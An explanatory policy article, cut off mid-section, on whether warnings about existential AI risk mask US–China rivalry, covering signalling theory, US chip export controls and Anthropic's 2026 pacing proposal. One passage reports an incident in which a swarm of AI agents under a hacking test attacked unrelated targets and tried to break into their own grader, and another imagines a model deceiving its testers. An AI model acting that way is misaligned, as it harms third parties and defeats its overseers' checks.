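# Existential AI Risk as Cover for Rivalry Between States, and How Such Warnings Can Be Made Credible

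## What the suspicion is, and why statements alone do not remove it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity with permanently and drastically worse prospects. The usual argument for this risk involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AGI might lead quickly to superintelligence, as AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then speed up the research again. People might then lose control of agents much cleverer than they are. Experts disagree about how soon this could happen, and whether it could happen at all. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts,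 the combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that many now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the change.

The people who give this warning are often building the technology themselves. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, points out that Silicon Valley's leaders describe doomsday scenarios but keep racing, and say China leaves them no choice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes several similar passages from AI companies' submissions on US federal policy, including OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises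 Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

To Beijing, a warning from this source can look like one more argument for holding China back. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, described American proposals to control AI as an attempt to make China accept an order "partly defined by American companies". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering" after the head of Anthropic, another American AI company, called in September for both a global slowdown and continued chip restrictions on China. President Xi Jinping had expressed the worry in general terms in July,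 in remarks that Thorbecke quotes, when he said he wanted AI "always under human control" and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

Americans are suspicious of Chinese motives too. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) advises American negotiators to walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety promises for looser export controls. Sheehan also thinks Americans cannot simply believe a Chinese official who says that Beijing takes some risk "very seriously".

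### Three situations that look alike from outside

A government that suspects a rival's warning may be facing any of three situations, and it matters a good deal which.

The warning may be insincere, with the speaker invoking a danger they do not believe in to gain something else, such as a lead over the rival. This is the clearest case of instrumental use, which means invoking a danger mainly for some other gain, whether or not the danger is real. It is also the hardest to establish, because doing so requires evidence of what the speaker privately believes.

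A speaker may also believe every word of the warning and attach a self-serving remedy to it. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other institutions, a partnership of the United States and its allies to build the most advanced models, on the ground that such models carry serious safety and security risks. The partnership would also prolong the period in which limits on chips keep China from the cutting edge. Nothing in the proposal suggests that its concern about safety is a pretence, and it includes monitoring and verification to reassure adversaries who could feel threatened. But a reader in Beijing can see that the United States and its allies would end up holding the technology. Most of the disputed American proposals are probably of this kind, since people usually find it easy to believe in a danger when the remedy suits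 them.

Finally, a rival can misread even a sincere warning that makes no one-sided demands. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes in *Beyond the AI Race* that where trust is this low, each side can see strategy even in well-intentioned proposals for cooperation. Confusion about who is speaking makes this worse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. The analysts treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst who thinks this way will take a company's warning for a government's. The word "existential" is also ambiguous. Patell and Guest use it for threats to the survival of a particular country, but they note that discussions of AI often use it for threats to humanity as a whole. A Chinese strategist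 could agree that AI is an existential threat and mean that American AI threatens the Chinese state.

A self-serving motive for warning of a danger does not show whether the danger is real. It is a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker, and in this case some exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Shanghai AI Lab built its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the results similar to his company's. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-regarded Chinese foreign policy institute, has warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological and financial security problems. A Chinese official can therefore accept the danger on Chinese authority and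 still distrust the American remedy. Much of the present quarrel seems to be about the remedy. Yuyuantantian did not deny that there are "genuine security threats"; it wanted both sides to decide together how to separate them from "mere technological competition".

### The security dilemma

The standard explanation of why a state would see a precaution as an attack comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the dilemma as the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the household without threatening the neighbors, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended.

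Jervis analyzed the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. They all prefer the stag, but each stays only if he expects the others to stay. If a hunter voices his doubts, the others become more likely to expect him to leave, and so more likely to leave themselves, which makes his doubts reasonable. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each player gains by defecting even if the other cooperates, and in a single round defection is the only rational choice.

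Whether two states racing to build superintelligence are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on what they believe about it. If they believe the first to build it would gain lasting dominance, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they believe nobody could control it, as Rendall and colleagues fear, building it first is worth little, and the situation is closer to a Stag Hunt, in which each holds back provided the other does. A state that believes the existential warning therefore has a reason to slow down, so a state bent on winning would want its rival to believe it, and would send the same warning as a state that is honestly afraid.

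Jervis thought the security dilemma is driven most by the fear of being exploited, that is, of holding back while the other side does not. That fear is strong where a small lead might grow into a decisive one, and stronger where neither side can see what the other has. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is hard to count, unlike missiles or aircraft. According to the summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai has described the result as a paradox in which the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create.

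Governments often fail to see their own part in this. Jervis quotes the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt. An American official who takes Chinese complaints about safety rules as proof that China means to build something dangerous makes the same mistake, as does a Chinese official who takes American worry about Chinese models as proof of a plan to contain China. Jervis thought that Britain made the opposite error in the 1930s, when it was too conscious of the dilemma and treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo. The theory explains how two defensive states can come to look aggressive to each other, but neither state can use it to determine whether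 the other really is defensive.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Reassurances do little to remove the suspicion. Scholars of international relations call a statement cheap talk if making it requires the same sacrifice from a sincere speaker as from an insincere one. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances, which honest and deceitful governments alike will give, as the textbook case.

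A costly signal is an action that is much easier for a sincere party to take than for an insincere one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two main kinds. A leader can tie hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish the leader for breaking it. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that can't be recovered whatever happens next.

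Fearon wrote about how states convey what they will fight for. Reassurance is a somewhat different task, and Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when distrustful states can achieve it. A cooperative gesture is risky because the other side may exploit it. Kydd's central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state from making it, but safe enough that a trustworthy state still will. Kydd applied the model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects the model predicts, though the players had far less at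 stake than states do.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, carried these ideas over to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It used a list of four mechanisms:

- Tying hands: public commitments to test and evaluate AI models, or votes in multilateral bodies.
- Sunk costs: licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, or large investments in testing facilities.
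- Instalment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future: continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start and can partly recover: investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

CSET also warned that signals may not work as intended. Companies lead much of the development of AI, and they may weigh the downsides of an action differently from their governments. If the United States talks about "democratic AI," it could lose the goodwill of partners who do not share its values and be accused of hypocrisy.

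### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much the difference between talk and action can matter. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a government's warning is sincere. Of sincere governments, 95% would make a public statement about the danger, and so would 80% of insincere ones, because it requires no sacrifice and looks good. Of 1,000 such governments, 285 of the 300 sincere ones and 560 of the 700 insincere ones would make the statement. About 34% of the 845 statements would therefore come from sincere governments, so hearing one should barely raise the rival's estimate from 30%.

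Now suppose the government makes a sacrifice that 60% of sincere governments would make but only 10% of insincere ones would. Of the governments that would make it, 180 are sincere and 70 are insincere, so the chance that this one is sincere rises to 180 in 250, or 72%.

| What the rival observes | Sincere governments that do this | Insincere governments that do this | Chance of sincerity afterwards (30% before) |
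|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| A costly step | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| No costly step, where one was possible | 40% | 90% | 16% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Once a step that requires sacrifice is known to be available, declining to take it counts against the speaker. In the last row, it halves the rival's estimate. This hurts honest governments that have good reasons to decline, such as secrets they need to protect.

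A step raises the rival's estimate of sincerity only if sincere governments are more likely to take it than insincere ones, and spending a lot of money does not guarantee that difference. If the step were such useful camouflage that 55% of insincere governments would take it, a rival that saw it would put the chance of sincerity at 32%, whatever the step cost. Patell and Guest think advanced AI creates this problem. They discuss an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, but their reasoning also applies here. When AI could bring overwhelming power, an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from calming its rivals while it builds, so it will gladly sink costs and wait. Tying hands also becomes less effective, because a state that has escaped all constraint need not fear foreign audiences, and voters may not punish a leader for breaking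 a promise to an adversary. A state's intentions can also change once it has that power or when a new government takes office.

Patell and Guest think reassurance may still work. These objections are strongest if the rival is certain that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States will abuse it. A real adversary is unsure of all three, so several modest signals together may be enough to keep it from doing something drastic. Patell and Guest prefer reducible costs to most of the alternatives. One example is assets that a government places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its word, though they admit that nobody has much experience with such arrangements.

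Talk also has some value, at least when it is long and technical enough. Sheehan argues that dialogue often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. A delegation can easily recite concern, but it would have a harder time faking months of work on how to test a model. Sheehan cautions that this gives confidence in the other side's understanding, not its intentions.

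### What suspicion does to cooperation

The most direct damage is that a government that thinks its rival is probably insincere will discount whatever the rival says about AI, including true and urgent warnings. Xiao raises a case in which this could be dangerous, where one country's AI system malfunctions and the failure looks to its rival like a coordinated attack. That country would need its rival to believe quickly that the failure was an accident. Because AI acts fast and leaves little time for persuasion, it would have to rely on credibility it had already earned.

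Suspicion also weakens advocates of more caution in each country. Xiao writes that the language of a race makes it politically difficult to pursue cooperation without seeming to concede advantage, which is close to seeming disloyal. A Chinese scientist who argues for limits on dangerous models may be repeating, in good faith, what an American company has just said while asking for restrictions on China. Colleagues who believe the American warning is a trick can then dismiss the scientist as a foreign agent, or at best a dupe. An American who proposes sharing safety methods with Chinese laboratories can face the same suspicion. These advocates matter because, as Sheehan argues, the most important decisions about AI safety will be made inside the two countries rather than in talks between them.

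Sheehan expects leaders on both sides to "assume the worst" if they lack information about each other's testing and safeguards. Each would believe that the other had abandoned safety to win the race. That may be wrong, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But an American government that believes otherwise will hurry, and Chinese leaders who see this will have more reason to hurry too. Jervis's hunter similarly persuades the others to leave by doubting that they will stay.

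### Four questions to ask of a safety measure

If statements cannot settle the matter, a rival has to look at what a government or company does. The four questions below test whether a measure is credible to a rival. They are this reference's own, based on the ideas above, and not an established standard. A measure can do badly on them and still be prudent.

1. Does it bind its author? A rule that falls only on the rival suits a government that fears AI and a government that merely wants to stay ahead, so the rival cannot tell from it which one it faces. Yuyuantantian made this point a condition of serious talks when it demanded, as Bloomberg reported, that the United States first prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The demand may be a tactic. It is still a fair one, and it applies equally to Beijing, whose calls for global rules would carry more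 weight if more Chinese developers published safety tests. Thorbecke cites a count by the research group Concordia AI in which only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release over the past year.

2. Does it cost its author? The worked example shows why this matters, and also why the size of the cost is a poor guide. Safety tests that a company would run anyway to please its customers reveal little. Giving up a product, a market or some months of a lead reveals more, because a party that cared only about winning would be slower to do it.

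3. Can the rival check it? A promise that nobody outside can observe is cheap talk again, even if keeping it is painful. Jervis thought inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, since it calms immediate fears and gives warning of later ones. Breaking a large bargain into small steps helps in the same way, because each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. Ease of checking is no proof of fairness, however. An analysis from Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls the chip trade a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity", and it happens to be a test that the United States would pass by selling China chips.

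4. Does it ease if the rival meets a stated safety condition? Suppose a government justifies a restriction by the danger of unsafe AI, and the rival then makes its AI demonstrably safe. If the restriction stays, safety was not the whole reason for it. A condition that the author states in advance lets the rival find this out, and gives it something to gain by complying. There is a price. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* presents a model in which rewarding cooperation encourages hostile states to cooperate too, so that cooperation becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. With the figures above, if a reward tempted 40% of insincere governments to take the costly step, where only 10% would have taken it before, the step would raise the estimate to 39% and not to 72%. Sheehan has a further objection, that safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country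 will not succeed, and that chips should therefore stay out of the bargain. This is a strong argument against conditions that a rival can meet with promises. It has less force where the condition is a safeguard that inspectors can see working, since the safeguard protects people on both sides whatever the motive for installing it.

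## American controls on AI chips

Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad. The United States applies them to the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. American officials have nearly always justified the controls openly by rivalry with China, and have hardly mentioned the danger that AI might pose to humanity as a whole. Chinese officials often cite the controls as evidence that American talk of safety is a pretext, but the official texts do not quite support that charge.

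### The stated reasons, from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, introduced the first broad controls in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and the bureau would deny most applications by default. Americans also needed a licence to help make the most advanced chips inside China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for.

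The bureau gave mainly military reasons. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China used AI to watch its citizens "without regard for basic human rights", and noted China's announced aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

All of these dangers come from what the Chinese state might do with AI that works as intended. The bureau repeatedly mentioned weapons of mass destruction, but it feared that China would build better warheads. It did not mention AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or AI that escapes its developers' control. This matters for diplomacy because Beijing could share a fear of terrorists or of runaway AI, but could hardly share a fear of its own army.

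The bureau revised the controls a year later, in a rule also titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then made a slower chip for China, the H20, that stayed within the new limits.

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the bureau went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "diffusion rule" would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It also added a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The control covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose developers keep the weights secret.

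This rule appealed to safety more openly than any of the other chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security spoke of "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion" of AI, and the White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks or carry out mass surveillance. These are dangers of misuse, some of which could be catastrophic, but the White House did not list loss of human control among them. In the same announcement, it said that the world's AI should run "on American rails", so it also wanted to keep a lead.

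The rule never took full effect. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an account by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that in May 2025 the bureau told its officials not to enforce it, just before companies had to start complying. The Trump administration complained that the rule would stifle American innovation and offend the countries in the lower tiers. These commercial and diplomatic objections did not depend on the models being any less dangerous.

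The administration also changed its mind about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China would need a licence, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it relented, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. In December President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue.

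The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumed refusal with a case-by-case review, which the bureau justified by the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and leadership in AI. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the existing bans on military use still apply. The conditions do not require the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities. The government takes its 25% through a separate import tariff, which it can charge because the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through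 the United States for testing.

In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Beijing criticised the guidance, but lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

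The larger change came in November. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule restricting this, which the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of processing performance. The limit equals roughly 760 H200 chips, a small cluster for frontier training. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips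 going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick saw a high risk that buyers would pass them on.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train "advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", which a reader in Beijing could easily mistake for a reference to the existential risk argument. It is probably just the new official name for AI, since Trump ordered the change in September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. Johnson connects the rule to concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, but the bureau's announcement mentions only sensitive technology, national security and closing a way around existing limits. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives'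 committee on China, said more bluntly that the rule would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

The November rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, which was the only export rule the United States had written for powerful models themselves. At the end of 2026, the United States sells China better chips than it did two years earlier, but tries harder to stop Chinese companies from renting the best ones.

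### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

In March 2025 the Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which means Americans need a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. The department accused the academy, along with several Chinese companies, of developing AI, supercomputers and chips for users with close ties to China's military. The academy, a non-profit research institute, denied the charge and asked to be removed from the list.

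A year earlier the academy had hosted a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI should never cross. This does not disprove the military charge, since an institute can work for an army and also worry about runaway AI, as several American laboratories do. But the listing made it legally risky for Americans to deal with one of the few Chinese bodies that brought the two sides together on AI safety.

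The law allows Americans to talk to people at a listed institute, and the export rules do not cover published research. But an American might well need a licence to give the academy unpublished software for testing models, and cautious lawyers tend to advise against much more than the law prohibits. In 2019, after the Chinese company Huawei went on the same list, the IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. It is unclear how much contact the Beijing academy lost, because researchers rarely disclose that they decided against inviting someone.

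### Anthropic's models and the distillation dispute

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, describes the result as licensing in practice, though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

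This is the best evidence so far that Washington will restrain its own companies as well as China's. But export controls by nature restrict what foreigners may have, which weakens the evidence. A Chinese official could see the June order as a safety measure, or as a sign that Washington treats the most capable models as national assets and wants to decide who gets them. A domestic safety law that applied to every developer and included the reasons for it would be harder to interpret the second way.

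The dispute over distillation also mixes safety concerns with competition for advantage. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. Beijing has dismissed American accusations of this kind as groundless.

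Anthropic justified its complaint on safety grounds, saying that a copied model can gain the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. It also argued that the copying strengthened the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The safety reason may be right, and testers could check it by asking the suspected copies for dangerous help and comparing their answers with Claude's. But stealing a product hurts its maker's business whether or not the copy is dangerous. A company that cared only about revenue would make much the same complaint, so Beijing learns little about Anthropic's motives from it. A Chinese reader may also recall that American developers trained their own models on much of other people's writing without asking.

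### The argument that safety rules would let China win

Some American companies and officials also cite China as a reason not to regulate AI at home. They argue that safety rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the world's most powerful AI would come from an authoritarian state. OpenAI made a version of this argument in a March 2025 submission that warned of the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions and asked for relief from state AI laws. In an interview that May, Vice President JD Vance wondered whether Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI if the United States paused and China did not. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws stated that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

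The argument has some merit. If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it matters who builds it, and a rule that only one side obeys could let a less careful developer take the lead. This concern applies best to rules that would delay developers by months, such as a long pause in training, and poorly to a duty to publish safety tests or report accidents, which is a small burden for a large company. China also regulates its developers, requiring them to register models before offering them to the public, although it uses this requirement largely to police political content.

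The controls undercut warnings that the same government gives Beijing about AI. Chinese officials can see that Washington treats advanced AI as too dangerous for China to have the chips to build it, but not dangerous enough to justify slowing an American company. These positions are consistent if the danger lies in who controls AI, but very hard to reconcile if the danger is that nobody will be able to control it, because an American system that escaped control would threaten Americans too.

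A government that refuses domestic AI safety rules gives others reason to doubt its sincerity, as it does whenever it declines a sacrifice it could make. Citing China as the reason adds to the doubt, because an American official who does so is more or less telling Beijing that winning comes first. Any Chinese ministry can then cite American haste as a reason to resist rules on Chinese laboratories.

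### Time for safety, or containment

Defenders of the controls can justify them on military grounds whether or not Beijing believes their reasons, because a government that fears a hostile army's AI has good grounds to withhold the chips. Jervis's point about Britain in the 1930s supports their case, since a state can also do great harm by treating an aggressive rival as merely insecure.

The safety argument for the controls is that they give American developers time to fix dangerous models before Chinese competitors catch up. Suppose an American developer is eight months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor and discovers that its new model deceives its testers. It can spend five months on the problem and still release first. If it leads by one month, each week of testing puts that lead at risk, and its managers will feel great pressure to call the model good enough. Chips are also easier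 to control than ideas or people, because a few companies make the best ones. Fewer developers at the frontier would mean fewer parties to any later agreement, and Beijing might take that agreement more seriously if it had something to gain, so some defenders would keep the controls as leverage. Anthropic, which has long advocated the controls, also makes the argument about time.

Critics answer that Beijing has learned from the controls what Americans mean by "security". Since 2022 official American texts have used the word for warheads, surveillance, technological superiority and delivery times for American customers. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients include companies that must obey the rules, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier models, "for military and civilian purposes". When an American diplomat calls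 runaway AI a security risk, a Chinese counterpart has four years of these texts to suggest that the word means something else. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the American lead and leverage will shrink, but the distrust will remain.

In April 2025 the American government required a licence to sell the H20 because the chip might go into a supercomputer. Four months later it allowed sales in return for a share of the revenue, though the payment did not make the chip any less useful to an army. A defender can reply that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and takes business from Huawei, which makes competing chips. That policy is coherent and may be wise, but its aim is to win a market, so it supports the Chinese reading. Chinese regulators were also wary of the H20. In July 2025, after American lawmakers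 proposed building location checks into chips, they summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down.

The critics have the stronger argument about what the controls communicate, but the defenders may still be right about what they achieve. That depends largely on whether developers use the lead to work on safety. An eight-month lead gives them time for this only if they slow down instead of trying to get further ahead, and the officials who want to keep the lead have often been the same ones who say that America must not slow down.

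### How the controls do on the four questions

The controls restrict American chip companies, which lose sales, but they do not limit what American developers may build. The January 2026 rule even protects those developers' supply of chips. The main exception is the three weeks Anthropic spent without its best models. That interruption resulted from a decision about particular models, and there was no general standard that a Chinese official could compare with Beijing's own rules.

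The controls have cost American companies money. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in a single quarter after the government restricted exports of its H20 chip in April 2025. But a government that only wanted to stay ahead would accept such losses as readily as one that feared for humanity, so Beijing can learn little from them about Washington's motives. When Washington takes a share of chip sales, it also offsets some of the cost with income.

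China can check the controls more easily than almost any other measure in this field, because Washington publishes the rules and Chinese buyers learn which chips they cannot buy. But this only confirms what was already clear, that the United States is restricting chips. China cannot check whether American developers are using the extra time the controls give them to make their models safer. Inspection under the January 2026 rule is also one-sided, since the laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States.

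On the last question, the record is fairly clear that Washington has eased the controls in return for things other than China meeting a stated safety condition. It loosened them in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. It also suspended a September 2025 rule that would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. This was part of a trade truce in which China put off new limits on its exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic devices need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington will ease the controls in exchange for minerals or money but not for safer AI.

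A safety condition would not be hard to write, because the bureau already requires exporters to prove who will use an H200 and to have a laboratory test the chips. It could offer easier licences to buyers who let independent examiners test their models for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Sheehan's objection that safety work done as a concession tends to be half-hearted would still apply, as would the military case against selling the chips at all. Beijing would also be unlikely to admit examiners approved only by Washington, so the two governments would first have to agree on the examiners.

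## Anthropic's 2026 plan to slow AI, and China's reply

Chip controls may give American developers time, but nothing obliges them to use it for safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that they do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, and asked Washington to slow China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed the essay. The first Chinese replies came within two days and were hostile.

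### Two reasons and three steps

Both of Amodei's reasons concerned loss of control. One was that AI, by his account, had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good at helping to build their successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to break into the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds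 of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Unlike the official reasons for the chip controls, this danger is one Beijing could share.

By "pacing" Amodei did not mean a halt. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside examiners would confirm that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. With today's models, he believed, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

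1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives a team of outside examiners ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help judge both the finished models and the way the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever its competitors did, and named METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, as a possible examiner.
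2. Coordination among democracies. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements could break the law, so governments would have to help.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

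### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese developers (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, he said, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which would not be pacing themselves, would overtake them.

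Amodei therefore wanted to protect America's lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep China from buying advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and to curb smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. The Commerce Department restricted that use two months later. Amodei also wanted action against unauthorised distillation and tighter security at AI companies. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026).

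An example with invented figures shows how the two halves of the plan work together. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and both sides advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and it is gone in 16 months. Now suppose chip controls hold Chinese companies to 80% of the original American speed. At half speed, the Americans then lose only 0.3 months of their lead each month, so it lasts about 27 months. If they slow only to 80%, they keep the eight-month lead indefinitely.

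The American slowdown therefore depends on the controls. A person who sincerely feared losing control of AI, and who did not trust China to slow down voluntarily, could honestly arrive at this plan. But the plan also puts much of the burden of American caution on China, and a Chinese reader will notice that first.

### From May to November

Amodei wanted to hold China back long before he wanted to slow AI development. After the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model near the frontier, he told ChinaTalk that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because the race he worried about was one between evenly matched countries.

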